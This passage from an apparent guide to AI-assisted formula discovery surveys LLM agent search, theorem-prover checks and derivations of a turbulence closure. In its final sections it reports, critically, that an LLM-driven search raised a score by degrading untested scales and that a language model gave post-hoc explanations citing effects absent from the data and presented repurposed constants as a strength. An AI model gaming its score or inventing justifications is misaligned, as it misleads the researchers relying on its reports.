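Validity checks can also run during the search, so that faulty candidates go back for repair. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tried this on models that predict the stress in a material from its deformation. One language-model agent, the Creator, writes a program for a neural network that computes the elastic energy stored in the material. The program then differentiates this energy to get the stress. The candidates are therefore networks, but they must meet the same physical requirements as a written formula.

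A second agent, the Inspector, reads the program and checks it against nine requirements. If the Inspector reports a violation, the Creator revises the program. After the first accepted model, the Creator makes two more versions, and the most accurate of the three becomes the result.

Most of the nine requirements are forms of the checks described above. The energy and the stress must be zero when the material is undeformed, and the energy must never be negative. Rotating the specimen must not change its energy. If the material has no preferred direction, turning it before deforming it must not change the energy either. Deforming the material through a closed cycle must take no net work. The other requirements concern the symmetry of the stress, the response to extreme changes in volume, and ellipticity, a condition on how the energy curves that keeps the material stable.

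Separate numerical programs tested the accepted models at dozens of deformations. In the closed-loop tests, the net work had to stay below 1% of the total work along the path. These programs can establish that a model violates a constraint, but they cannot rule out violations they did not find.

The team used four datasets:

- human brain tissue, with 17 points for each of three kinds of loading
- rubber, from experiments published in 1944, with 15 points for each of three kinds of loading
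- a synthetic rubber with a known law, with the same number of points
- pig skin, which is stiffer along its fibres, with 402 points

They ran each set-up ten times per dataset with two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, both of which have newer versions. In a third set-up, the Inspector could run the numerical tests when it was unsure. The table gives the share of accepted models that passed all the numerical tests.

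| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector with numerical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Each percentage covers about 120 models, from ten runs on each of four datasets and three versions per run. Opus's gain from the Inspector is therefore only about six models, or one and a half standard errors even if the versions in a run were independent. Kimi's gain of 13 points is about two standard errors. Kimi's larger gain, to 83%, came when the Inspector could take measurements instead of only reading the program.

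The Opus Inspector caught few faulty models. In a sample of the models it rejected, 97% passed the numerical tests, a slightly higher share than among those it accepted. Only one had a real violation, an energy that was not zero at rest. Most of the false alarms concerned ellipticity. Kimi was right about 63% of the models it rejected, but it accepted many bad ones, most often models that broke material symmetry.

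The Inspector could also make the results worse. Tacke and colleagues repeated the synthetic rubber experiment with prompts that named the nine requirements without explaining them. Opus alone still passed in 83% of cases, but none of its 30 models passed with the Inspector. The Inspector had flagged requirements as possibly unmet when the models already met them. In response, the Creator kept adding a term that broke material symmetry. The term was based on the determinant of the deformation, which measures the change in volume. When the Inspector could run the numerical tests, 90% passed.

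Those 30 failures may matter less than they appear to. Rotating a material does not change the determinant, but reflecting it reverses the determinant's sign, and the symmetry test includes reflections. No real deformation turns a specimen into its mirror image. In a material that keeps its volume, the added term would probably not change any measurable stress. A failed check therefore needs interpretation before anyone discards the formula.

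The Inspector did not generally reduce accuracy. Nearly every run on the two rubbers fit the data almost perfectly with or without it, although one Opus run with the Inspector reached an R² of only 0.66. On pig skin, Kimi working alone averaged an R² of 0.59 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The average rose when the Inspector was added and rose again with the numerical tests. The best valid Opus model for skin reached an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for a network designed by experts.

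Brain tissue was harder to model. The best valid Opus model had an R² of only 0.45 in tension, while the best expert model reached 0.96. The expert model describes deformation by how far the tissue stretches along three perpendicular directions, which better captures the difference between tension and compression. Tacke and colleagues had required a different description for all four materials, so even a model that met every physical requirement could not use the description that suits brain tissue best.

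## Trying to derive the formula from the theory

Finding out whether a formula follows from the base theory, and is not merely consistent with it, requires trying to derive it. This usually takes more time and skill than the earlier checks, so it makes sense only for a formula that has already done well on sealed data and outside the range of the search.

### How to attempt a derivation

1. List the base theory's assumptions and mark those that serve only to simplify the mathematics. For the pendulum, the rigid rod describes the apparatus, but sin θ = θ is a convenience.
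2. Drop one of these simplifications and expand the theory beyond the order that textbooks normally keep.
3. Compare the expansion with the formula, term by term. The variables and powers should match first, then the coefficients. A fitted coefficient can absorb terms that the formula leaves out, as the pendulum's 0.0667 did. The fair comparison is therefore with the coefficient that the full expansion would yield if someone fitted the same short formula to it over the same range.
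4. For each term without a match, look for an extra assumption that would produce it, such as air resistance. Write this assumption next to the formula and look for separate evidence that it holds.
5. Replace the fitted coefficients with the derived ones and repeat the earlier tests. If the predictions become much worse, either the match is a coincidence or the fit was compensating for something the theory leaves out.

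### A formula for eddies too small to simulate

In a recent case from turbulence research, an automatic search found the terms and the researchers then derived them. The search used sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a fixed list, rather than a language model, but deriving the result would take the same work either way.

A computer model of the atmosphere or ocean calculates the flow on a grid and cannot represent eddies smaller than the grid spacing. Its velocities are averages over a small region of width Δ. The equations of fluid motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. For two velocity components u and v with averages U and V, the difference is

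τ = average(uv) − UV.

This quantity is the subgrid stress, τ. The model calculates U and V but not average(uv), so it needs a formula for τ that uses only U and V. Specialists call such a formula a closure.

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, searched for closures in detailed simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of a fluid heated from below. For the stress they repeatedly found the form

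τ = (Δ²/12)(UxVx + UyVy),

where a subscript marks the rate of change in that direction. Theorists had already derived this formula in the 1970s. It reproduced the true stresses with a correlation above 0.95, yet coarse simulations that used it became unstable.

The team traced the failure in two-dimensional turbulence to energy. Real turbulence passes energy from large eddies to small ones and also back again, but this closure transfers none in either direction. A short calculation confirms it. Write Ux = g, Uy = h and Vx = j. Since the fluid cannot be compressed, Vy = −g. Apart from the factor Δ²/12, the stresses are

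- τxx = g² + h²
- τxy = g(j − h)
- τyy = g² + j².

The energy passing to the small eddies at each point is

−[τxxUx + τxy(Uy + Vx) + τyyVy] = −g[(g² + h²) + (j² − h²) − (g² + j²)] = 0.

It is zero for any values of g, h and j, so no choice of coefficient could have fixed the formula. The formula had lost a whole physical process, and this had gone unnoticed because its correlation with the stress was very high.

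### Changing what the search had to match

In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) repeated the search with a different criterion. They used four kinds of two-dimensional turbulence, chosen to resemble the jets and vortices of the atmosphere and ocean. For each, they ran a detailed simulation, averaged it onto grids 4 to 64 times coarser, and calculated the true stress. They used 100 samples for the search and 20 for testing.

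The list had 930 possible terms, built from derivatives of the velocities up to the eighth order, their products, and terms for the recent history of the flow. The regression program fits coefficients to all the terms, drops those whose coefficients are too uncertain, and repeats until every remaining coefficient is certain enough. A looser limit on the uncertainty leaves more terms in the formula. The usual practice is to loosen the limit step by step and stop when loosening it further barely raises the correlation with the true stress.

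Under that rule, the search returned the old second-order formula again. The team then required the formula to reproduce the transfer of energy between scales as well, counting the flow towards small eddies and the flow back from them separately. With this requirement, results kept improving beyond the second-order formula, and the search continued to a longer one with products of second derivatives. Loosening the limit further added products of third derivatives but improved the results little.

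Both criteria were applied to the same list of terms, so the longer formula was available under either one. No result included the terms for the flow's history.

### Deriving the new terms

The researchers recognised the longer formula as the start of a Taylor series only after the search had found it. A Taylor series is the standard way to write a smooth function as a sum of terms in its derivatives. The derivation below is a shorter way to get the same terms.

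Take one dimension first, and let u = e^(ax) and v = e^(bx). Suppose the averaging is Gaussian, which means that nearby points count most and the weights follow a bell curve. The curve's variance is Δ²/12, the same as for an equal-weight average over a width Δ. Averaging e^(ax) in this way multiplies it by e^(a²Δ²/24). So U is u times e^(a²Δ²/24), V is v times e^(b²Δ²/24), and the average of uv is uv times e^((a+b)²Δ²/24). Because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, it follows that

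average(uv) = UV × e^(abΔ²/12).

Subtracting UV and expanding the exponential gives

τ = UV × (abΔ²/12 + a²b²Δ⁴/288 + a³b³Δ⁶/10368 + ...).

Each differentiation of U brings down a factor a, and each differentiation of V a factor b, so abUV is U′V′ and a²b²UV is U″V″. The stress is therefore

τ = (Δ²/12)U′V′ + (Δ⁴/288)U″V″ + (Δ⁶/10368)U‴V‴ + ...

A general flow is a sum of waves, and each wave is an exponential with imaginary a. The relation is linear in u and in v, so it also holds for the sum. In two dimensions, each term sums over every combination of directions, so U″V″ becomes UxxVxx + 2UxyVxy + UyyVyy.

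The first term is the second-order formula, and the first two terms together are the fourth-order formula, which the new criterion selected. Its coefficients depend only on Δ, and it has no constant to fit.

The formula can be checked on a sine wave. If u and v are both sin(kx), with the wavenumber k chosen so that k²Δ²/12 = 0.5, averaging multiplies the height of the wave by e^(−0.25) = 0.779. The mean of u² is 0.5 and the mean of U² is 0.5 × 0.779² = 0.303, so the exact mean stress is the difference, 0.197. The second-order formula gives 0.5 × 0.303 = 0.152, and the next term adds (0.5²/2) × 0.303 = 0.038, for a total of 0.190.

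The same calculation for other wavelengths shows where the formula becomes inaccurate. The table gives the share of the exact mean stress that each version recovers.

| Wavelength | k²Δ²/12 | Second order | Fourth order | Sixth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7Δ | 0.1 | 95% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 2.6Δ | 0.5 | 77% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1.3Δ | 2 | 31% | 63% | 83% |
| 1.0Δ | 3.29 | 13% | 34% | 57% |

In the team's simulations, Δ is twice the grid spacing, so the last row corresponds to the shortest wave the grid can represent. The fourth-order formula works well when most of the motion is in longer waves, but poorly when much of it is in waves close to that shortest length.

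### What the derivation settled

The simulations fit this pattern. Jakhar and colleagues found that runs with the fourth-order formula stayed stable as long as the grid captured more than 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of its rotation that gives more weight to small eddies than energy does. Every run with the second-order formula became unstable, whatever the resolution. The stable fourth-order runs also reproduced the frequency of extreme vortices, which the standard closures underestimated in the harder cases.

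The derivation does not prove that a simulation will be stable, because it concerns only the average of a product and contains almost no fluid mechanics. Even the agreement on energy is partial. The fourth-order formula transfers only about 62% of the true amount of energy between scales, and the sixth-order formula about 78%. The sixth-order formula matches the exact stress more closely, but it had no advantage in the simulations. Only running the simulations could show whether they would be stable and whether the closer match would improve the forecasts.

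The derivation also depends on the kind of average. An equal-weight average over a width Δ leads to the same first term, but the next term in one dimension becomes

(Δ⁴/720)(U″V″ − U′V‴ − U‴V′).

Someone who fitted the coefficient of U″V″ to data from that kind of average would have no reason to expect 1/288. A real weather model doesn't apply either average exactly, since its effective smoothing comes from the grid and the numerical method. Jakhar and colleagues similarly noted in their earlier study that the "true" stress depends on how the researcher filters the detailed simulation. The type of average is therefore one of the assumptions to list with the formula.

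The team says anyone could have derived the fourth-order formula decades ago. They say nobody had taken this closure to higher order, because the reason for its failure was unclear and most researchers preferred formulas that kept simulations stable. The search gave a reason to calculate the next term.

### AI-Descartes: testing candidates with a theorem prover

The turbulence team had to recognise the series themselves. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) gave this step to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement from axioms, which are the theory's assumptions written as exact logical statements.

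A conventional symbolic regression program, with no language model, first proposes several formulas that fit the data. The prover then tries to derive each one from the axioms. If it fails, the system estimates how far the formula is from one that the axioms imply.

One example concerns a gas sticking to a surface. Irving Langmuir's theory has five axioms:

- The surface has S0 sites, of which S are empty and Sa are occupied, so S0 = S + Sa.
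- Molecules stick at a rate k1pS, where p is the pressure.
- Molecules leave at a rate k2Sa.
- The two rates are equal.
- The amount of gas on the surface, q, is Sa.

Setting k1p(S0 − Sa) equal to k2Sa and solving for Sa gives

q = S0Kp/(1 + Kp), where K = k1/k2.

The regression program produced q = p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) from Langmuir's measurements of methane on mica. No prover could derive those two numbers, because the axioms contain only the symbols S0, k1 and k2. The team therefore replaced the numbers with free constants c1 and c2 and asked whether q = p/(c1p + c2) follows from the axioms for some positive values of c1 and c2. The prover confirmed that such values exist.

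It doesn't report which values work, but comparing the fitted formula with the derived one gives c1 = 1/S0 and c2 = 1/(KS0). The fitted numbers therefore mean that the surface can hold at most S0 = 1/0.00927 = 108 units of gas, and that K = 0.00927/0.0759 = 0.122.

Derivability with free constants is weaker than derivability with exact ones. It shows that the form follows from the theory for some values of the constants, and the user still has to check that the fitted values are possible. For another gas and surface, the program proposed

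q = (1.74p² + 7.61p)/(p² + 9.29p + 0.129).

The prover timed out, but the team derived this form by hand from a version of the theory with two kinds of site. Solving for the physical quantities gives capacities of about 0.82 and 0.92 and values of K of about 72 and 0.11. All four are positive, so this fit is physically possible. The same form with other positive coefficients could have required a negative capacity.

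### Distance from a derivable formula

A fitted constant is almost never exactly right, so requiring an exact match would reject many useful formulas. Cornelio and colleagues therefore measure how far a candidate's predictions are from those of the formula that the axioms imply. The prover receives the axioms and a bound, such as 1%, and tries to prove that the candidate's prediction is always within that bound of the implied formula's, which doesn't need to be written out. The system then narrows the bound by repeated halving.

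The team applied this to the orbital periods of binary stars, using Newton's laws as axioms. In suitable units, the formula derivable from these laws is p = √(d³/(m1 + m2)), where p is the period, d is the distance between the stars, and m1 and m2 are their masses.

| Candidate for the period | Error against the data | Distance from the derivable formula |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of four dissimilar terms | 0.0023 | 0.0059 |
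| (√d³ + m1³m2/√d)/√(m1 + m2) | 0.0032 | 0.0038 |
| √(d³/(0.9967m1 + m2)) | 0.0058 | 0.0014 |

The better a candidate fit the data, the further it was from the theory. The best-fitting candidate was furthest probably because it followed measurement errors in a dataset of only five pairs of stars.

Like fit, distance from the theory at the data points can mislead, so the system also calculates the largest difference over the whole range of the inputs. One candidate formula for planets around other stars was within 11% of the theory at every data point but off by a factor of more than 550 elsewhere in that range. The system also extends the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. If the distance grows, the formula probably depends on that variable in the wrong way.

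A third dataset shows how a fitted term can correspond to the first term of an expansion. Atomic clocks run slightly slow when they move. From measurements at speeds up to 36 metres per second, the regression program proposed a fractional change of −0.00563v², in units of 10⁻¹⁵. Relativity gives √(1 − v²/c²) − 1, where c is the speed of light, and this expands to

−v²/(2c²) − v⁴/(8c⁴) − ...

With c = 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, the first coefficient is 0.00556 in the same units, so the fitted value is 1.3% too large. The prover verified that the fitted formula stays within 2% of relativity from 37 metres per second to 10⁸ metres per second, a third of the speed of light. At two thirds of the speed of light, where the later terms matter, the fitted formula is about 12% too low. No clock in the data moved near those speeds, so this range comes entirely from the theory.

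### Results on the Feynman equations

The team also tested the system on 81 of the 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, leaving out those with trigonometric functions. They gave each program ten data points with 1% noise. AI-Descartes' candidates included the right formula for 49 of the 81 equations, compared with 40 for PySR, the best of the other programs. Only 13 of the 49 were exact, and the rest had small errors in a constant.

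These figures measure the regression program, not derivation. Cornelio and colleagues ran the complete system on only five of the equations because they had to extract the axioms from the lectures by hand. The prover derived one formula, qvB/p, exactly and the other four with free constants. In one of those four, the fitted formula was 0.5022qvr and the true one was qvr/2.

All five attempts succeeded, but the team had chosen equations for which axioms were available and for which the regression program had already found the right form. The result therefore doesn't show how often attempts would fail on new formulas. Writing the axioms is likely to be the main obstacle for other users too, since few theories are written in a form that a prover can read.

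### AI-Hilbert: fitting data and axioms together

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after the regression program has chosen its candidates. If none of them is derivable, the theory does not help to find a better one. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, put both into a single optimization problem. Their system looks for a polynomial q, with the law written as q = 0, that minimizes

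(sum of |q| over the data points) + λ × (distance of q from the axioms).

A large λ favours agreement with the axioms, and a small one favours agreement with the data.

The axioms are also polynomials that equal zero. If each axiom is multiplied by any polynomial, the sum of the results must be zero wherever all the axioms hold. So any law the system can build as such a sum is derivable, and the multipliers are its proof. Axioms that are inequalities need extra conditions on their multipliers. The distance is the size of the coefficients left over after the best choice of multipliers.

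One example is finding a formula for the speed u of a liquid flowing through a pipe at a distance r from the centre, given the pipe's radius R and length L, the liquid's viscosity μ and the pressure drop Δp. G is the pressure gradient along the pipe, and c0 and c2 are unknown constants.

| Assumption | Expression that equals zero | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The speed is quadratic in r | u − c0 − c2r² | 4rLμ |
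| Viscous and pressure forces balance | 4c2μr − rG | L(r² − R²) |
| The liquid is at rest at the wall | c0 + c2R² | 4rLμ |
| The pressure falls evenly | LG + Δp | r(r² − R²) |

Multiplying each expression by its multiplier and adding the four products makes every term with c0, c2 or G cancel. What remains is

4rLμu − rΔp(R² − r²) = 0,

which gives the textbook law u = Δp(R² − r²)/(4Lμ). The system found the multipliers without any measurements, and anyone can check them with school algebra. The table also exposes the assumptions. A physicist who doubts that the speed is quadratic knows exactly which row to question.

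If the axioms are incomplete, the leftover terms may indicate what is missing, and the data help to choose among the remaining possible laws. In a small artificial example, Cory-Wright and colleagues supplied two axioms, x² + y² = 2 and y = x³, and looked for the law x = y. The system needed one data point when it had the axioms and a preference for short formulas, and two when it had only the axioms. With neither, it needed all four points and returned x³ = y³.

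Inconsistent axioms are more dangerous because a contradiction can be used to prove anything, so every formula would have a distance of zero. The system can limit how many axioms a derivation may use, so that it can use the data to favour a consistent subset.

The method works only when the axioms and the law are polynomials. Laws with fractions or roots can still qualify, because rearranging can remove them. Kepler's law, for example, becomes G(m1 + m2)p² = 4π²d³, where G is now the gravitational constant. Exponentials, logarithms and sines have no exact polynomial form, which excludes many rate laws in chemistry. A user could enter cos(θ/2) as a separate variable, but the system would have no information about how it changes with θ.

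Users also need to be careful with the distance because it compares coefficients, while AI-Descartes compares predictions. Changing the unit of a length from metres to millimetres changes a polynomial's coefficients by different factors, so the measured distance between the same law and the axioms can grow or shrink. Users should scale the variables before they start and use the same scaling for every candidate.

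### Letting a language model propose the assumptions

A language model can write a derivation quickly, but the derivation may include a false step that reads as convincingly as the true ones. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) propose having the model suggest the assumptions and write the proof, a scientist accept or reject each assumption, and Lean 4 check the steps. Lean 4 is a language for writing proofs in a form that a computer can verify completely.

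In a test of the procedure, two language-model agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted four tasks. Each agent worked alone and could search the internet and ask for more information. The agent revised any proof that Lean rejected. Once Lean accepted a proof, the scientist reviewed its assumptions and conclusions and could send it back. Both agents eventually produced accepted proofs for all four tasks.

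| Task | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next ball from a box is black | 313/384 | 313/384 |
| Average estimate of the fish in a lake | 5,870 to 5,880 | about 3,388 |
| When to add salt to heating water | adding it at once is no slower | adding it at once is no slower |
| Time for coffee to cool from 90°C to 60°C | about 22 minutes | 30 to 32 minutes |

The scientist had to read only 16 to 97 lines for each proof, while the complete proofs had 115 to 428 lines. But the tasks were small, and none of them started from an established theory and a proposed refinement, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can derive an evolved formula.

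The coffee answers show how much a derivation depends on its assumptions. Both agents assumed a room at 20°C and a rate of cooling proportional to the difference in temperature, which makes the time ln(7/4) divided by a cooling constant. But Claude assumed that the mug stores no heat, while GPT-6.1 Sol included the mug, using dimensions it chose itself. Both proofs are valid, but neither establishes how fast a particular cup will cool.

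The fish estimates are even less certain. Claude's average falls to about 2,800 if the fish are easier to detect than it assumed, and rises to about 17,000 if they are harder. The two agents also used different models of how surveys miss or miscount fish. Medvedev and colleagues count both agents' answers as correct, which can only mean that each follows from its accepted assumptions.

Some of the reported numbers were not part of the proofs. Lean confirmed only that Claude's coffee time was between 1,100 and 2,100 seconds (18 to 35 minutes). The figure of 22 minutes came from an ordinary calculation. A reader should check that the summary matches the statement that was proved.

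### What a formal proof cannot certify

A proof that Lean accepts, like any other valid derivation, can rest on false assumptions. Lean also cannot check whether the measurements are accurate or whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. Medvedev and colleagues leave those judgments to the scientist, who therefore needs to know both the subject and the proof language.

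Letting an agent propose its own assumptions creates a further risk, because a suitable assumption can make any formula derivable. For the pendulum, an agent could assume that the period increases by the fraction 0.0667θ². The fitted formula then follows in one step, and Lean would accept the proof. Real cases would be harder to spot, since the assumption might be about how some quantity that nobody has measured varies.

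For every added assumption, a reviewer can ask whether anything supports it apart from the fit of the formula it helps to derive, and whether it implies anything else that someone could measure. An assumption about air resistance passes because it also predicts that the swings will shrink, while the assumption about 0.0667θ² predicts nothing beyond the formula itself.

### Derived, contradicted or not yet derived

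After an attempted derivation, the formula may be derived, contradicted by the theory, or not yet derived.

Anyone using a derived formula should record its assumptions, the order at which the expansion stops, and whether the constants are exact or free. The fourth-order turbulence formula is derived for a Gaussian average, up to terms in Δ⁶. Langmuir's formula for methane is derived with free constants.

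A contradiction requires a case in which the axioms and the formula cannot both be true. One candidate for the methane data was

q = (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p).

This formula had about a third of the derivable formula's error. But below p = 0.41 it predicts a negative amount of gas on the surface, which Langmuir's axioms rule out. The lowest pressure in the data was 2.7, so comparing the formula with the data could not reveal this problem.

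Taken strictly, a theory contradicts almost every fitted formula, because the fitted constants are never exact. The pendulum formula with 0.0667 disagrees slightly with mechanics at every small angle. The user should set a tolerance and a range beforehand, then ask whether the theory contradicts the formula by more than the tolerance within that range.

A contradiction can also count against the theory. Cornelio and colleagues replaced one axiom of relativity with the assumption that light behaves like a thrown object, which implies that moving clocks don't slow down. Every formula fitted to the clock data then contradicted the axioms, even within the range of the measurements, because the substituted axiom was wrong. If a formula's improvement in fit is well established, the user should examine the base theory's assumptions before rejecting the formula.

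The formula is not yet derived if nobody has found a proof or a contradiction. This status depends on the effort spent and on the list of axioms. Cornelio and colleagues gave the prover 14 candidates for the two gas datasets. It proved two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine. The team later derived two of the nine by hand from the two-site theory. A few simple checks showed that neither version of the theory can produce the other seven, because each broke at least one basic requirement that every Langmuir formula satisfies, such as a positive amount of gas at every pressure.

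A failed proof can also result from a missing axiom. When the team removed the axiom for the rate at which molecules leave the surface, the prover could no longer derive Langmuir's correct formula. It found a counterexample with two sites, one of them occupied, at a pressure of 0.5 and with k1 = k2 = 1. The formula gives 2 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67 occupied sites, but the remaining axioms also allow 1. They allow 0.67 as well, so they neither prove nor contradict the formula.

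The user can distinguish a missing axiom from a contradiction by adding the formula to the axioms and looking for a case that satisfies all of them at the counterexample's inputs. If one exists, as it does here, another assumption is needed to settle whether the formula holds. If none exists, the theory contradicts the formula. An undecided formula may still be right, as Planck's law was before Planck derived it.

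## Reading an evolved formula and the model's explanation of it

A formula that nobody has derived can still be readable, and its terms may offer clues to where it will fail. But a reader who knows what every symbol stands for may still not know whether another term would have worked as well, or what a fitted constant measures. Formulas from language models often come with a fluent explanation. The model may have written this explanation after the search had selected the formula, in which case it played no part in the selection.

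### Measuring what each term contributes

Most searches score only the whole formula, but the method in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* scores each term separately. Every formula in this method is a weighted sum of terms, such as w1x + w2√x. One round of the search runs as follows.

1. A language model proposes about five new terms, after seeing which terms earlier rounds kept and dropped.
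2. A program finds the weights that best fit the training data.
3. The program sets one term's weight to zero, leaves the other weights alone, and measures how much the squared error rises on a second set of data. This rise is the term's influence. The program repeats the step for every term.
4. The six terms with the most influence go on to the next round.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated lung tumour with a known equation. The tumour's volume x changes at the rate

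x × [ρ ln(K/x) − bC − αd − βd²],

where C is the concentration of a chemotherapy drug, d is the radiation dose and the other letters are constants. Without treatment, growth stops when x reaches K. With the constants of the simulation, the growth part is 0.1389x − 0.01453x ln x, which makes K about 14,200.

In 12 of 25 runs, the search found both growth terms. In the other 13, √x took their place, usually together with ln x. One example run produced a formula with 1.544√x − 1.708 ln(x + 1) for the growth part. At a volume of 500, this expression gives 23.9, close to the true 24.3. At 14,200, where the true tumour stops growing, it gives 168.

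The radiation terms were even harder to tell apart. None of the 25 runs found the d² term. The researchers attribute this to its small coefficient, since β is 0.00398 and α is 0.0398. But at a dose of 2, the d² term supplies a sixth of the radiation's effect, which is too much to go unnoticed. Another example run suggests a better explanation. It produced one formula with 0.04776d and a later one with 0.02388d², and both fitted the test data to within rounding error. That is possible only if every dose in the data was 0 or 2, the two values at which d² equals 2d. The fitted coefficient 0.04776 equals α + 2β, so it combines two constants from the theory.

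| Radiation dose | True effect | Formula with d | Formula with d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0438 | 0.0478 | 0.0239 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 0.0955 | 0.0955 |
| 3 | 0.1552 | 0.1433 | 0.2149 |

A doctor who used the second formula to plan a dose of 3 would overestimate the effect by 38%.

The lay summary of *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* describes the result as an equation in which every term is meaningful. The influence score supports only the weaker claim that each term is useful to this formula on these data. The square root was useful enough to survive in 13 runs, although the true equation doesn't contain one.

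### MadEvolve: reconstructing the early universe

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolves whole algorithms, which are harder to read than a sum of six terms. Its system follows AlphaEvolve's loop but tunes each candidate's constants before scoring it, as LLM-SR does.

The main task was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. Sound waves at that time left a slight excess of matter at a characteristic distance, which astronomers use as a ruler. Gravity has since moved the matter and blurred the ruler. The standard method smooths the present density, uses the result to calculate how far gravity has moved the matter, and then moves the matter back. The calculation uses the Zel'dovich approximation, a first-order theory in which matter travels in straight lines.

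The score compares the reconstruction with the true initial density, which is known in a simulation. Both densities are sums of waves. For waves of one length, the correlation is

r = ⟨R I*⟩ / √(⟨|R|²⟩⟨|I|²⟩),

where R and I are complex numbers that give the height and position of a wave in the reconstructed and the initial density, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the angle brackets average over all waves of that length. The score is the average of r over wavelengths from about 630 down to 13 Mpc/h, a unit of about 4.9 million light years in these simulations.

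Li and colleagues ran the search twice. One run started from the standard method and lasted 1,165 generations. The other lasted 386 generations and started from the iterative method, which repeats the standard correction eight times with less and less smoothing. They believe the iterative method is the best human-designed algorithm of its kind. Both searches scored every candidate on a single simulation. The table gives results on nine other simulations.

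| Algorithm | Score | Real-space correlation | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.752 | 0.344 | 9.7 |
| Evolved from the standard method | 0.924 | 0.581 | 76.1 |
| Iterative method | 0.933 | 0.660 | 32.7 |
| Evolved from the iterative method | 0.959 | 0.639 | 37.1 |

The algorithm evolved from the standard method has ten adjustable constants instead of two, the most the prompt allowed. The largest improvement was at wavelengths around 16 Mpc/h, where the correlation rose by about 0.40. The algorithm still performed slightly worse than the iterative method, which the language models never proposed during that run even though it is well known.

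The refined iterative method scored better than the original but did worse on real-space correlation, which compares the two densities point by point. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the formula for r allows at least two possible causes. One is that errors in the height of the waves do not affect r. Suppose the true density is the sum of two equally high waves, and a reconstruction puts both in the right place but makes one of them three times too high. Then r is 1 at both wavelengths, while the point-by-point correlation is (1 + 3)/√(2 × 10) = 0.89. Another is that the score covers only about an eighth of the waves the grid can represent. The rest are shorter than 13 Mpc/h, and the search could make them less accurate without hurting the score.

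The team also tested the algorithms on a grid twice as fine. The one evolved from the standard method still outperformed that method. The refined iterative method, with its constants unchanged, still outperformed the original at intermediate scales but did worse at small ones. Li and colleagues had expected this, because the coarse grid gave the search no information about those scales, and they suggest that evolving on a finer grid might help.

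### Constants that no longer mean what the theory says

The algorithm evolved from the standard method adds terms that resemble the second-order terms of perturbation theory, in which the Zel'dovich approximation is the first order. In the theory, the coefficients of these terms follow from the equations of gravity, but in the evolved algorithm they are free parameters that the optimizer tunes to raise the score.

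A fitted value that differs from the theoretical one is hard to interpret, because several of the algorithm's terms overlap. One stage uses a quantity called I2, and a later stage uses the squared density δ² and the squared tidal field s², which measures how strongly gravity stretches matter in some directions and squeezes it in others. All three come from the same nine second derivatives of the gravitational potential. In suitable units, the three unmixed derivatives add up to δ, and the sum of the squares of all nine is s² + δ²/3. I2 is half the difference between δ² and that sum, so

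I2 = δ²/3 − s²/2.

A formula containing 0.6 × I2 is therefore identical to one containing 0.2δ² − 0.3s². In the evolved algorithm, this equivalence is only approximate, because the later stage works on a density that the earlier one has already corrected. But the coefficient of I2 still depends on the coefficients of the other two terms, so comparing it with theory makes little sense while all three coefficients are free.

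MadEvolve's third task was to predict the pressure of hot gas from simulations that contain only gravity. According to the generated report, the evolved program repurposed constants from the step that moves particles to set length scales in the gas physics. The language model called this "parameter hijacking" and presented it as a strength because the number of constants did not rise. A reader who relied on the constants' original names would misread the formula.

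### Explanations written after the selection

After the search ends, MadEvolve produces its reports in three steps. First, a program traces the winning algorithm's ancestry back to the starting algorithm. The system then gives a language model the code of both algorithms, a table of their scores and some background on the scientific field, and instructs it to suggest a physical reason for each change. Finally, the system combines these suggestions into a report. For the reconstruction task, the background covered perturbation theory and displacement fields, so the explanations unsurprisingly use those ideas.

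A human expert then compared the reports with the code. The algorithm evolved from the standard method smooths the density by different amounts in different directions. The language model justified this as a correction for redshift-space distortions, which occur because galaxies' motion changes their apparent distance. The simulations give true positions, so they contain no such distortions. The fitted amounts of smoothing were almost equal in all directions, and removing the difference by hand did not significantly change the results on the test simulations. The team thinks the idea came from the literature, and that the single training simulation may by chance have been slightly uneven. Smoothing by direction could still help with real surveys, where the distortions exist, but it does not explain this algorithm's score.

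An explanation can describe a step correctly but omit the most obvious reason for it. The refinement of the iterative method makes no change to waves longer than 30 Mpc/h. The language model described this as the refinement's most innovative aspect because it protects scales the iterative method already recovers well. The two algorithms do perform identically there, but the scoring rule also encouraged this choice. An early version of the score was a plain average, and the search raised it by worsening the recovery of the long waves that matter most for the ruler. The team then added a penalty of ten times the worst loss at any wavelength above about 31 Mpc/h. A candidate that leaves those waves unchanged avoids the penalty regardless of whether the physics justifies doing so.

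Claims of novelty need a separate check, because the language model compares the winner only with the algorithm the search started from. In the gas task, the main innovation was to calculate pressure as density times temperature. The expert confirmed that the code does this, which matches the physical definition of pressure. But the published human method behind the baseline already models density and temperature separately and multiplies them, while Li and colleagues had started from a simplified version that does not. They did not investigate in detail whether the new formula for temperature is physically reasonable, and said that references to published equations would have helped.

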